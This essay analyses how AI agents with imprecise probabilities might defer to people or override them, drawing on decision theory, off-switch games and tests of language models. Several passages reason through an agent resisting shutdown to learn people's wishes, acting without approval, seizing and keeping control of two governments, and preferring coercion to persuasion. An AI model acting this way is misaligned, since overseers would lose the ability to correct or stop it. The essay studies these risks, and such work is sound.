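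Bewley also admits that rationality allows an agent to favour its status quo but doesn't require it to. The baseline therefore depends on the agent's history or on whoever designed it. Suppose someone adds 13 dollars to the bet, so that it is worth between 1 and 65 dollars. Bewley's agent takes it. It then turns down a swap for the mirror-image bet on the event not happening, also with 13 dollars added, because neither bet is better under every probability it considers. If the offers had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up betting against the event.

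### Turning down free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a sharp Bayesian can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before acting. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate this with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin selects an urn, and the agent may take a bet that wins 100 dollars if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 60 dollars if it is white. Betting without looking has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 dollars. An agent that first learns which urn was selected will bet only if it is the black one, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 dollars. Looking lets the agent choose the best act for each result, and the average value of those acts can't be lower than the value of any single act chosen in advance.

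Bradley and Steele then suppose that the agent has no idea how the ten black and ten white marbles are divided between the two urns, which still hold ten each. Before the coin lands, the chance of drawing black is 0.5 however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 20 dollars under every probability function in the set. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −60 to 100 dollars. A maxmin agent then refuses the bet, whichever urn was selected. Because the agent can foresee this, it expects 0 from looking and 20 dollars from not looking, and it would pay almost 20 dollars to avoid learning which urn was selected.

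Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but they don't conclude that credences must be sharp. They prefer a rule that excludes an act only if some other available act is better under every probability in the agent's set. An agent following this rule may pay to stay ignorant but is never required to, and they report that no rule for sets of probabilities can do better. This guarantee is weaker than Good's, and the difference would matter a great deal to a reasoner whose main advantage was its data, because evidence that widens a range of probabilities before narrowing it might be quite common.

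### Changing plans midway

The maxmin agent could avoid the problem by looking and then betting regardless of what it sees. It doesn't, because it reevaluates the bet after looking, like the agent offered a rain ticket or a dry ticket after a coin flip.

Infra-Bayesian offsets would make the agent stick to its plan, so it would bet 60 dollars on black from an urn about which it knew nothing. Over a thousand such games, however the marbles were divided each time, an agent that stuck to its plan would average about 20 dollars a game, while one that kept reconsidering would win nothing. An agent that expects to play often therefore has a strong reason to keep its plan, even though the bet would look reckless to someone who met the agent only at that moment.

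Bewley's rule makes plans more stable, because an agent drops a plan only for something better under every probability. He argues that this also protects the agent from money pumps. But an agent that ignores an unlikely event when planning can end up with a worse plan. Bewley describes someone who borrows against an uncertain income and ignores a small chance that somebody will later offer her insurance. When the offer comes, buying isn't better under every probability, so she declines. If she had allowed for the offer from the start, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure, which would have been better under every probability, however small the chance of the offer.

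Nobody can plan for every contingency. Bewley doubted that powerful computers would help, since "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity." A superintelligence would presumably have more imagination as well as more computing power, and would foresee ordinary events such as an offer of insurance, but not every possibility.

### Choosing among permitted acts

E-admissibility permits both taking and refusing the original bet, so the agent needs another way to decide. Levi allows secondary criteria such as security, which favours the permitted act with the highest minimum expected value. An agent that uses security refuses the bet. Suppose the agent is also offered the mirror-image bet, which wins 100 dollars if the event doesn't happen and loses 60 if it does, and can take at most one of the two. Under every probability, at least one of the bets has an expected value of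 20 dollars or more, so refusing both is never best and Levi's rule forbids it. The agent must then take one of the bets, although it would have refused either one on its own.

Levi gives an example with the same structure and accepts the result. He argues that when probabilities are indeterminate, the agent has no overall ranking of its options, so nobody should expect its choices to reveal one. A maxmin agent avoids this oddity by refusing both bets. It would still let a fair coin choose between them, since that is worth 20 dollars whatever *p* is. But once the coin had picked a bet, the agent would want to refuse it, so it would have to stop itself from backing out.

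Hill lists other ways to settle a choice that the probabilities leave open, including deferring it, choosing at random and picking one probability from the set. An agent that picks 0.5 and uses it consistently will behave the same way as the sharp agent. But its evidence supported 0.35 equally well, and with 0.35 it would have refused the bet.

Maxmin leaves fewer choices open, but its critics find its pessimism arbitrary too. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against the rule, objects that a maxmin agent acts as if nature always resolved part of the uncertainty against it, however strong the evidence that nature doesn't. A Bayesian also becomes cautious when there are signs of an opponent. The objection is fair when the shopkeeper uses maxmin, because rivers don't choose when to flood. It is much weaker when the agent faces Omega, who picks the questions that Bob will get wrong.

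How pessimistic the agent is also depends on the size of its set of probabilities. If a maxmin bettor's probabilities for drawing black from an unknown urn run from 0 to 1, she would rather bet on black from an urn known to have one black ball in a hundred. A narrower set can avoid this, but Hill points out that someone might use a narrower set because she knows more or because uncertainty bothers her less, and we can't tell which from her choices alone.

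He favours separating the two by letting the set of credences grow with the stakes. If a bet pays 100 dollars or loses 60, an agent might use credences from 0.4 to 0.6 and accept, because the expected value is at least 4 dollars. If the payoffs were in millions, it might want more confidence in the probabilities it relies on, widen the range to between 0.3 and 0.7, and refuse.

Two superintelligences could therefore have the same records and goals, agree that the evidence supports a range from 0.3 to 0.7 and nothing narrower, and still differ on whether to take the bet. To predict their choices, an observer would also need to know which rule each one followed, what would happen if it did nothing, and what it had already started doing.

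## Whether lasting uncertainty would make an AI agent cautious or reckless

Some AI safety researchers expect lasting uncertainty to make a powerful AI agent hold back and ask before it acts. Their arguments work for particular kinds of agent. An agent that refuses risky bets may leave people in charge because overruling them is risky. But the same rule can also lead it to take power away from people because it can't predict what they will do with it.

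### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that is cautious about novelty. It assigns a credence to each world model on a list and updates these credences by Bayes' rule. At every step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined credence exceeds a chosen threshold β. If four models have credences of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, a β of 0.8 keeps the top two and a β of 0.9 keeps the top three. The agent then applies maxmin expected utility to these models, so its set of probabilities comes from a single prior.

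The main result concerns things that have never happened, such as the release of a certain engineered microbe. The agent's list includes a pessimistic model that matches the true world until someone releases the microbe, after which every reward is zero forever. The pessimistic model and the true model make the same predictions until then, so no evidence can change the ratio between their credences before the release. When β is close enough to 1, the pessimistic model stays in the set, and any plan that releases the microbe has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan. If every plan has a worst case of zero, it asks a human mentor to choose.

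The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here *w* is the true model's starting credence and *c* is the ratio of the copy's credence to *w*. If *w* is 1/2 and *c* is 1/1,000, keeping this probability below 1 in 100 requires a β of at least 0.999995. The belief inertia that made the valve committee useless makes this agent safe. Its designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

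However, the guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones. The first vaccine against a disease is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave developing it to the mentor.

To decide whether to ask its mentor for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its credences, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world. It asks for help when that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Disagreement among its models isn't enough to make it ask, but makes asking more likely because it tends to lower the worst case. Over time the probability of asking falls to zero, since the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up choosing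 heads more than half the time.

So the agent asks for help less and less, but it stays pessimistic. The weak point in Cohen and Hutter's results is that they assume realizability, which means that the agent's list of models includes the true world. A list of every model that a program can express would meet that condition, but nobody could run an agent that used it. A practical agent would have a shorter list, which might lack the pessimistic model for the event that matters.

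### Letting people reach the switch

An agent can also be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

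Rob still gains by asking even when it is fairly confident, but the gain is smaller. If Alice's benefit lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the gain is 0.5 instead of the earlier 8. If Rob learned that her benefit lay between 30 and 50, asking would add nothing.

The argument also works for an agent with a set of probabilities. If Alice never makes a mistake, asking turns out at least as well as either booking or doing nothing, whatever the hotel is like. So asking is at least as good under every probability function in the set, and an agent using any of the usual decision rules loses nothing by asking.

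Human error can make deferring to a person worse than acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Neth supposes that Alice's answer misrepresents her wishes with some small probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or because she is fooling herself. In the case where booking is worth 40, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, Rob would book even after hearing "no", because there would still be a 16 per cent chance that Alice would like the hotel, and booking it would be worth about 2.8 on average.

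Whether a set of probabilities makes Rob more likely to ask depends on what Rob is unsure about. Suppose a good hotel is worth 45 to Alice and a bad one −5, and Rob uses maxmin.

| What Rob is unsure about | Worst case if Rob books | Worst case if Rob asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice will like the hotel (0.5 to 0.9), with a 2 per cent error rate | 20 | 22 | Rob asks |
| How often Alice's answers mislead (0 to 10 per cent), with a 0.9 chance that she likes it | 40 | 36.4 | Rob books |

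In the first case, Rob would keep asking until the error rate reached almost 10 per cent. In the second, Rob would have asked if it had used a single estimate of 1 per cent for the error rate. Doubt about people's wishes makes a maxmin agent defer more, but doubt about their competence makes it defer less. A superintelligence could easily have both kinds of doubt.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot inferred a person's tastes from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to the person, while robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also showed that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of a person's wishes will never ask, even if the person never errs.

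They also considered a person who can't tell two options apart. The value of asking the person is then a range, and the robot's choice may depend on whether it judges by the lowest or the highest value in that range, much as it does for a bet with unknown odds.

People may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, shows that an AI assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown when each knows things the other doesn't. In one example, a robot wants to delete some old files. The robot knows whether there is a backup, and the human knows whether anyone still needs the files. There is a backup half the time, and someone still needs the files half the time.

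| | Someone needs the files | Nobody needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| There is a backup | 3 | 3 |
| There is no backup | −5 | 1 |

If the robot always asks before deleting the files, the human approves when nobody needs them, which is worth 2 on average. When someone does need them, deletion is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and always asking is worth 1 overall. If the robot instead deletes the files when there is a backup and asks only when there isn't, the human can infer from the question that there is no backup, and the average rises to 1.75. The robot therefore does better by sometimes bypassing her, though always asking would do equally well if it could tell her whether there is a backup. But the paper found that adding a limited communication channel between the two can make the AI defer less.

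Neth adds that an agent with imprecise credences may avoid learning what people want, just as the maxmin agent would pay almost 20 dollars not to learn which urn a coin had selected. This applies when the agent is free to act as it likes after considering Alice's answer. Even an agent with precise credences may rationally turn down free information if it suspects that it will process the information wrongly, and exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for any machine to do in every case. Neth concludes that a proof of deference needs either strong assumptions that real AI systems may not meet or weak assumptions that imply little.

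Designers can't avoid this by making an agent as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but made it less useful, especially when it had many options.

### When the agent has learned all it can

An AI agent benefits from deferring to people because their decisions reveal what they want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that an able agent could get the same information by other means and would then have no reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group.

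Suppose an AI system is developing an island, and people want either a harbour or a nature reserve. The system thinks the two are equally likely. Building the one they want is worth 100, and building the other is worth nothing. Building half of each is worth 60 in either case. If people switched the system off, they would build what they want themselves, but less well, for a value of 70. When they reach for the off switch, the system lets them press it, because 70 is more than the 60 it expects from its own best plan.

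But it could also stop them from reaching the switch, study them until it knew which they wanted, and then build it, for a value of 100. Arbital adds that an agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named this possibility as a limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

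If the agent's list of possible wishes includes the true one, losing its uncertainty may be harmless, since a system that knows what people want can give it to them. According to Arbital, a starting set of goals that reliably led to people's real values would solve the whole problem. The danger is a list that leaves out the true wish. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. If it asked people about colours and they refused every one, it could explain the refusals only as mistakes. Each refusal would make it trust people less, and an agent that doesn't trust people's answers has no reason to defer to them.

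Uncertainty that no evidence could remove doesn't restore deference either. If the agent can't learn people's real interests from anything they do, then letting them decide has no special value. Arbital's agent would average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result. Suppose people on the island are going to build a harbour, which would be worth 70 if a harbour is really better for them and nothing if a reserve is, and no observation could reveal which. At even odds the harbour is worth 35, so a sharp agent overrides them and builds half of each, which is worth 60, and a maxmin agent does the same.

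Arbital's averaging assumes an agent with sharp credences, though, and Bewley's rule gives a different answer. If the agent's credence that a harbour is better runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the people's plan is worth anything from 7 to 63. Half of each is worth 60, which isn't better than the people's plan under every probability in that range. An agent whose status quo is to let people decide therefore leaves them alone for as long as its range stays that wide. This is the clearest case in which lasting Knightian uncertainty makes an agent defer, but it depends on the status quo. A system that had already started on its half-and-half plan would carry on building over people's objections, just as Bewley's agent keeps a bet already under way.

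### A system that predicts and doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) would rather avoid building such agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose a system called Scientist AI, which explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals in it. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses them to calculate the probability that an answer is true. Both represent their uncertainty explicitly, to avoid overconfident predictions. The system could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability exceeded a limit set by people.

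Predictions can change the world too, since a forecast about an election may influence the result. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has one correct solution, which a bigger computer can approximate more closely. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deceptive behaviour as developers train them with more computing power.

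More computing power brings the system closer to the probabilities implied by its data and prior, but it doesn't supply evidence that nobody has. For an action unlike anything anyone has tried, the probability of harm may come mostly from the prior. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose average probability of harm is above 1 per cent. The system has 98 per cent credence in a theory that gives an action a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and 2 per cent credence in a theory that gives it a 15 per cent chance. The average is about 0.4 per cent, so the guardrail allows the action. A stricter guardrail would block any action that is dangerous according to some reasonably plausible theory. It would stop this action and probably many useful ones, and someone would have to decide how plausible a theory must be to count.

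Still, removing the agent means that people, rather than the AI, have to choose without good odds. A system that reports "between 0.1 and 15 per cent" can leave the decision to them, and it has no plans of its own for them to interrupt. The proposal is weaker as a forecast because, as Bengio and colleagues recognise, companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents anyway.

### Controlling what one can't predict

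When an agent is uncertain about what people will do, caution may instead lead it to take control from them. Imagine an AI system with enough influence to take power from two rival governments. If it leaves them in charge, the result is worth 100 if they keep the peace and −60 if they go to war. The system's credence in peace runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so leaving them in charge is worth between −12 and 52, like the bet with the same payoffs. Taking control would be worth exactly −5, because people would lose their freedom but there would be no war.

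A maxmin agent takes control because its worst case is then −5, compared with −12 if it leaves people in charge. A sharp agent with a credence of 0.5 values leaving people in charge at 20, so it does nothing. A Hurwicz agent takes control if its weight on the worst case is above about 0.89. The maxmin agent takes over because it can't rule out that people will do badly, and none of these agents needs to be hostile to people or want power for its own sake.

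An agent with sharp credences would also take control if it put the chance of peace below about 0.34. But it would need evidence that war is likely, or a pessimistic prior, to put the chance that low. The maxmin agent would take control simply because nothing rules war out.

The sure −5 for taking control is the least realistic number in the example, because there is no record of an AI system governing two countries. If taking control could be worth anything from −40 to 10, its worst case would be worse than that of leaving people alone, and the maxmin agent would do nothing. Cohen and Hutter's agent would hold back for a similar reason, since in one of the world models it keeps, every reward is zero once an AI seizes power. A maxmin agent is dangerous when it is much less sure of what people will do than of what would happen if it took control.

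Greater ability could make that imbalance worse. A superintelligence might learn to predict its own machines and supply chains very well while remaining as uncertain as before about the politics of the next century. But it might instead understand people well enough to narrow its range of probabilities for their behavior too. If its credence in peace ran from 0.4 to 0.6, leaving people in charge would be worth at least 4, and it would have no reason to take over.

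Better alternatives would also make an agent less likely to take control. Suppose that helping the governments inspect each other's weapons would be worth between −3 and 50. Under maxmin, the agent would choose this over taking control, even though it leaves people free to go to war. A capable agent would probably find more such options than a human planner, and people could make control less attractive by making their commitments easier to verify.

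Unpredictability may also protect people. Heninger and Johnson argue that manipulation is easier for someone who can predict how a person will respond to whatever they see or hear. If chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person. This is plausible for a single message meant to steer someone's life for ten years, but less reassuring for a system that talks to the person every day and can adjust to their responses. A manipulator also doesn't always need to predict individuals. For example, an advertiser who knows that 3 per cent of a million people will respond doesn't need to know which 30,000.

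Coercion requires even less prediction. A jailer doesn't have to know what a prisoner will think next week, because a locked door holds him whatever he thinks. If unpredictability made persuasion unreliable but left coercion just as effective, a maxmin agent trying to avoid a bad outcome might prefer coercion. Heninger and Johnson's argument therefore gives some reassurance about subtle influence but little about a takeover.

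### Rules that allow drastic acts

Some rules neither require nor forbid taking control. Levi's E-admissibility permits either act, because taking control is best if the chance of peace is 0.3 and leaving people in charge is best if it is 0.7. The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties. If it falls back on security, as Levi allows, it takes control because that act has the better worst case. If it picks at random, it takes control half the time.

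Bewley's agent is safer here as long as its status quo is people governing themselves. Taking control isn't better under every probability, so the agent leaves them alone. But if it took control for a week during an emergency, its own control would become the status quo, and it would hand power back only if that were better under every probability. At 0.3 it isn't, since handing power back gives −12 and keeping it gives −5. The agent might therefore keep power indefinitely without any change in its goals or beliefs. Designers could define the status quo as human government, whatever the agent has already done. That seems a sensible precaution, but it would be hard to define exactly, because an agent that influences elections or food supplies may already have changed what human government amounts to.

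### The dangers of a sharp agent

An agent with sharp credences can be reckless because its prior is wrong. Neth extends the hotel example to a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident that people would approve, and suspects that their answers may be misleading, it carries out the plan without asking. This may be the right decision if Rob's prior is reasonable, but it is a disaster if the prior is strange. The reason for making an agent unsure of people's wishes was that nobody knew how to specify them correctly, and writing down the right prior may be just as hard.

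Data corrects some wrong priors but not all. If an agent starts with odds of a million to one that people want an orange sky, and each refusal is ten times as likely if they don't want one, then asking and being refused six times brings the odds to even. But an agent that starts out so confident may see no point in asking at all.

Sharp agents can also stake everything on tiny probabilities. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, the probability of any extra life is less than one in 10^21, so the person almost certainly dies that night. To avoid this outcome, the person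 must either pass up a vastly larger gain at some point to avoid a very small extra risk, or have intransitive preferences. Beckstead and Thomas find both options unattractive.

Nobody has good evidence about very small probabilities, which is a problem for an AI agent. Suppose a project might produce 10^20 units of value, and the same money would certainly produce a million units if spent on hospitals. If the project's chance of success is 10^−12, its expected value is 10^8 units, a hundred times that of the hospitals. If the chance is 10^−16, its expected value is 10^4 units, a hundredth of that of the hospitals. No forecasting record could distinguish these two probabilities, but a sharp agent that maximises expected utility has to settle on a single figure and may spend everything because of it.

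A maxmin agent whose probabilities for the project ran from 0 to 10^−12 would fund the hospitals. It would do much worse with threats. If the same range applied to a disaster that would destroy 10^20 units, it would act as if the chance were 10^−12 and give up almost 10^8 units to prevent it. Someone could exploit it just by describing a large enough disaster that it couldn't rule out.

Limiting how much any outcome can be worth removes both problems. Cohen and Hutter keep every reward between 0 and 1, so a one-in-a-trillion chance can't change the expected reward by more than a trillionth. But an agent already close to the maximum will then pass up almost any improvement to avoid a slight risk, which is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

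### Predictions

The table lists the conduct each position predicts and what would reverse it. The rows from maxmin to sharp credences use the two-governments example.

| Position | Predicted conduct | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Avoids being the first to cause anything unprecedented, and asks for help less and less often | A list of models that leaves out the true world or the relevant disaster |
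| Agent unsure of people's wishes (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Asks first and allows shutdown | Near-certainty about those wishes, or a belief that people often answer wrongly |
| Agent that expects to learn people's wishes (Arbital) | Resists shutdown so that it can learn and then act | A status quo of letting people decide, with doubts that never narrow. If its list includes people's real wishes, the resistance may do no harm |
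| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Reports probabilities and blocks actions that are too likely to cause harm | New kinds of action whose probability of harm comes mostly from the prior |
| Maxmin | Takes control | A worst case for control below −12, a credence in peace that never falls below about 0.34, or a safer third option |
| Bewley's rule | Leaves people in charge | Having already taken control |
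| E-admissibility | May do either | A tie-breaking rule, since security favours taking control |
| Sharp credence of 0.5 in peace | Leaves people in charge | A credence below about 0.34, or a tiny chance of a vast gain from taking control |
| Inherently unpredictable people (Heninger and Johnson) | Precise, long-term manipulation fails | Constant contact that lets the agent correct its course, or the use of force |

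## How present AI systems behave when the odds are unknown

Researchers have tested a few of these predictions on working systems. Aryal and colleagues programmed an infra-Bayesian agent with offsets and compared it with Bayesian agents on a two-armed bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know at the start which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000. The published figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of that loss on each pull of that arm.

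The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more, but none for whether the world was risky, so it judged each arm by the worse case. The Bayesian agents also had a probability that the world was risky, which the researchers set to either the correct value or a very wrong one. The greedy Bayesian always pulled the arm with the higher expected reward. An agent's regret is how much less it can expect to earn than an agent that knew everything about its world.

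| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1 per cent | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1 per cent | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The third row shows the harm a confident wrong prior can do. If the agent's credence in a risky world is *q*, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10*q* a pull, which beats the other arm's 0.3 only if *q* is below 4 per cent. A Bayesian that started with *q* at 10 per cent would therefore have been careful too. The one that started at 1 per cent kept pulling the trapped arm, usually until it suffered the loss.

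In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent had learned which arm gave more reward and was avoiding it. With the correct 1 per cent credence, the better arm has an expected reward of 0.6 per pull, so the agent's caution halved the reward it could have expected.

Both agents' hypotheses also included the risky worlds and specified which arm would hold the trap and how large the loss would be. The experiment therefore tests how agents act when the odds are unknown, but not when a possibility is missing from their hypotheses. If the designers had left the risky worlds out of these hypotheses, the infra-Bayesian agent would have pulled the higher-reward arm, just as the overconfident Bayesian did.

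In another bandit, Aryal and colleagues let the chance of a reward change at every pull, possibly under an opponent's control. The chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averaged 0.3 less per pull than the other arm would have given, compared with 0.5 less for an agent that always pulled arm 1. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose arm 2. They argue that the limits alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use.

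The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this game. Even if arm 1 gave higher rewards for a thousand pulls in a row, the agent would stay with arm 2, in case an opponent was luring it.

### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Nobody programs a language model to follow maxmin or Bewley's rule, so researchers offer it bets and see what it chooses. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mix. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion, meaning that the models almost always chose the known odds, and list this among the most notable differences between the models and people. They looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on.

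When the odds were stated, the same model followed expected value almost exactly and took the probabilities at face value. So risk aversion doesn't explain why it avoided the unknown urn. Its choices look more like maxmin than a sharp credence of 0.5.

Preferring the known urn in a single bet isn't enough to show ambiguity aversion, since Ellsberg's argument requires that preference whichever colour wins. *From Insurance to Urns* makes the related point that running a model on Ellsberg-style gambles is not the same as testing it for ambiguity aversion.

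The model may also be repeating what it has read, since Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a way to check for this, using a different bias, loss aversion. The experimenters tell a model that most people in an earlier study accepted certain coin-toss lotteries, or that most rejected them, and that the study had 10,583 participants or only 43. A model that copies people should follow the majority it is told about. The same method would work for urns.

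Tak and colleagues also found that the model's aversion to unknown odds depended on how they induced a mood. Studies suggest that sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. Writing sadness into the prompt made the model slightly more averse, but adding a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations made it less averse, especially when the stakes were high.

### How much the wording matters

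Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on risky choices and found that they fell into two groups. Reasoning models came close to maximising expected payoff. Their choices changed little with the order of the options, with whether the question was about gains or losses, or with whether they were told the odds or had to infer them from a history of outcomes. Conversational models were sensitive to all three. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference.

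Irrelevant details can also change a model's choices while barely changing the probabilities it reports. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models unrelated images before asking them to choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Pleasant images made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, but the probabilities they gave that the asset was good hardly moved and stayed close to what Bayes' rule implied. Inferring these models' credences from their choices would therefore have given the wrong credences.

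*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that contextual cues shifted models' choices between premium and standard products most when the models had no clear preference without the cue. If the same holds for bets, wording would affect models' choices most when the odds are unknown.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering seems to make models more consistent. Tak and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on complied better with the four axioms behind expected utility. But Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, argues that longer reasoning does harm when the evidence can't settle the question.

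Bogdan registered this prediction in advance and then tested it on seven models. The test used 31 questions meant to involve Knightian uncertainty, most of them long-range forecasts, and 14 controls with definite answers, such as multiplications. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from giving a one-line answer to reasoning at any length, for a total of 7,875 responses. On the 31 uncertain questions, only the option "cannot be determined" counted as correct.

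Models chose it 77.1 per cent of the time when they answered directly, 66.5 per cent when told to reason in up to three steps, and 62.1 per cent when told to reason with no limit on length. Accuracy on the control questions fell by less than two points.

The effect varied widely between models. It was large in three Qwen models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved in the same direction, but too little to be conclusive on their own, and the small model Phi-3.5 did better when it reasoned. In a stricter analysis that allowed the effect to differ between questions, the probability that reasoning did more harm on the uncertain questions was 93.5 per cent, just below the 95 per cent threshold Bogdan had set for the main analysis. None of the seven models was trained specifically to reason at length, so the test leaves out the kind of system that matters most here.

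The scoring is a bigger problem. One of Bogdan's sample questions asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30 per cent of the continent's total trade by 2030. A forecaster who knew the share was well below that might reasonably answer "no" with 95 per cent confidence, but the scoring would count this as an error. Someone who thinks every question has a probability would say a model has improved if it moves from "cannot be determined" to "no" after reasoning.

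One question from the pilot shows how hard such items are to write. It defines an invented kind of sequence by an inequality and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on qualifies. If the pattern continues, every term satisfies the inequality, so "yes" is a good answer, although the definition also mentions an unexplained "order". Longer reasoning led the pilot model to answer "cannot be determined" more often, and Bogdan counted this as recognising uncertainty.

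The study found that instructions to reason make several models more willing to commit to an answer, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to commit. Asking the models for probabilities and scoring those forecasts once the outcomes were known would test this.

### Coherence as models grow

If capable systems come to have sharp, consistent credences, more capable models should already be harder to exploit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested this by giving 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asking, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers.

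In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. A bettor who bought a third of a ticket on each part and sold a third of a ticket on the whole would gain a third of the difference, about 0.011 for every unit staked, whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This gives some support to the idea that developers who select for performance will also get coherence. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150 per cent tomorrow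 can still be coherent.

More information didn't always help. Adding a summary of the stock's past returns made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, but naming the company made it less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less coherent. Irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced more incoherence. This matters because most important decisions involve events that depend on one another.

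Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a consistency that Bengio and colleagues want to train into Scientist AI. Suppose a model thinks that a news source is careful with probability 0.7, that its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful, and 0.5 if it isn't. The model should then give the report a probability of

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. The average gap, measured in log-odds, was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it was 0.37.

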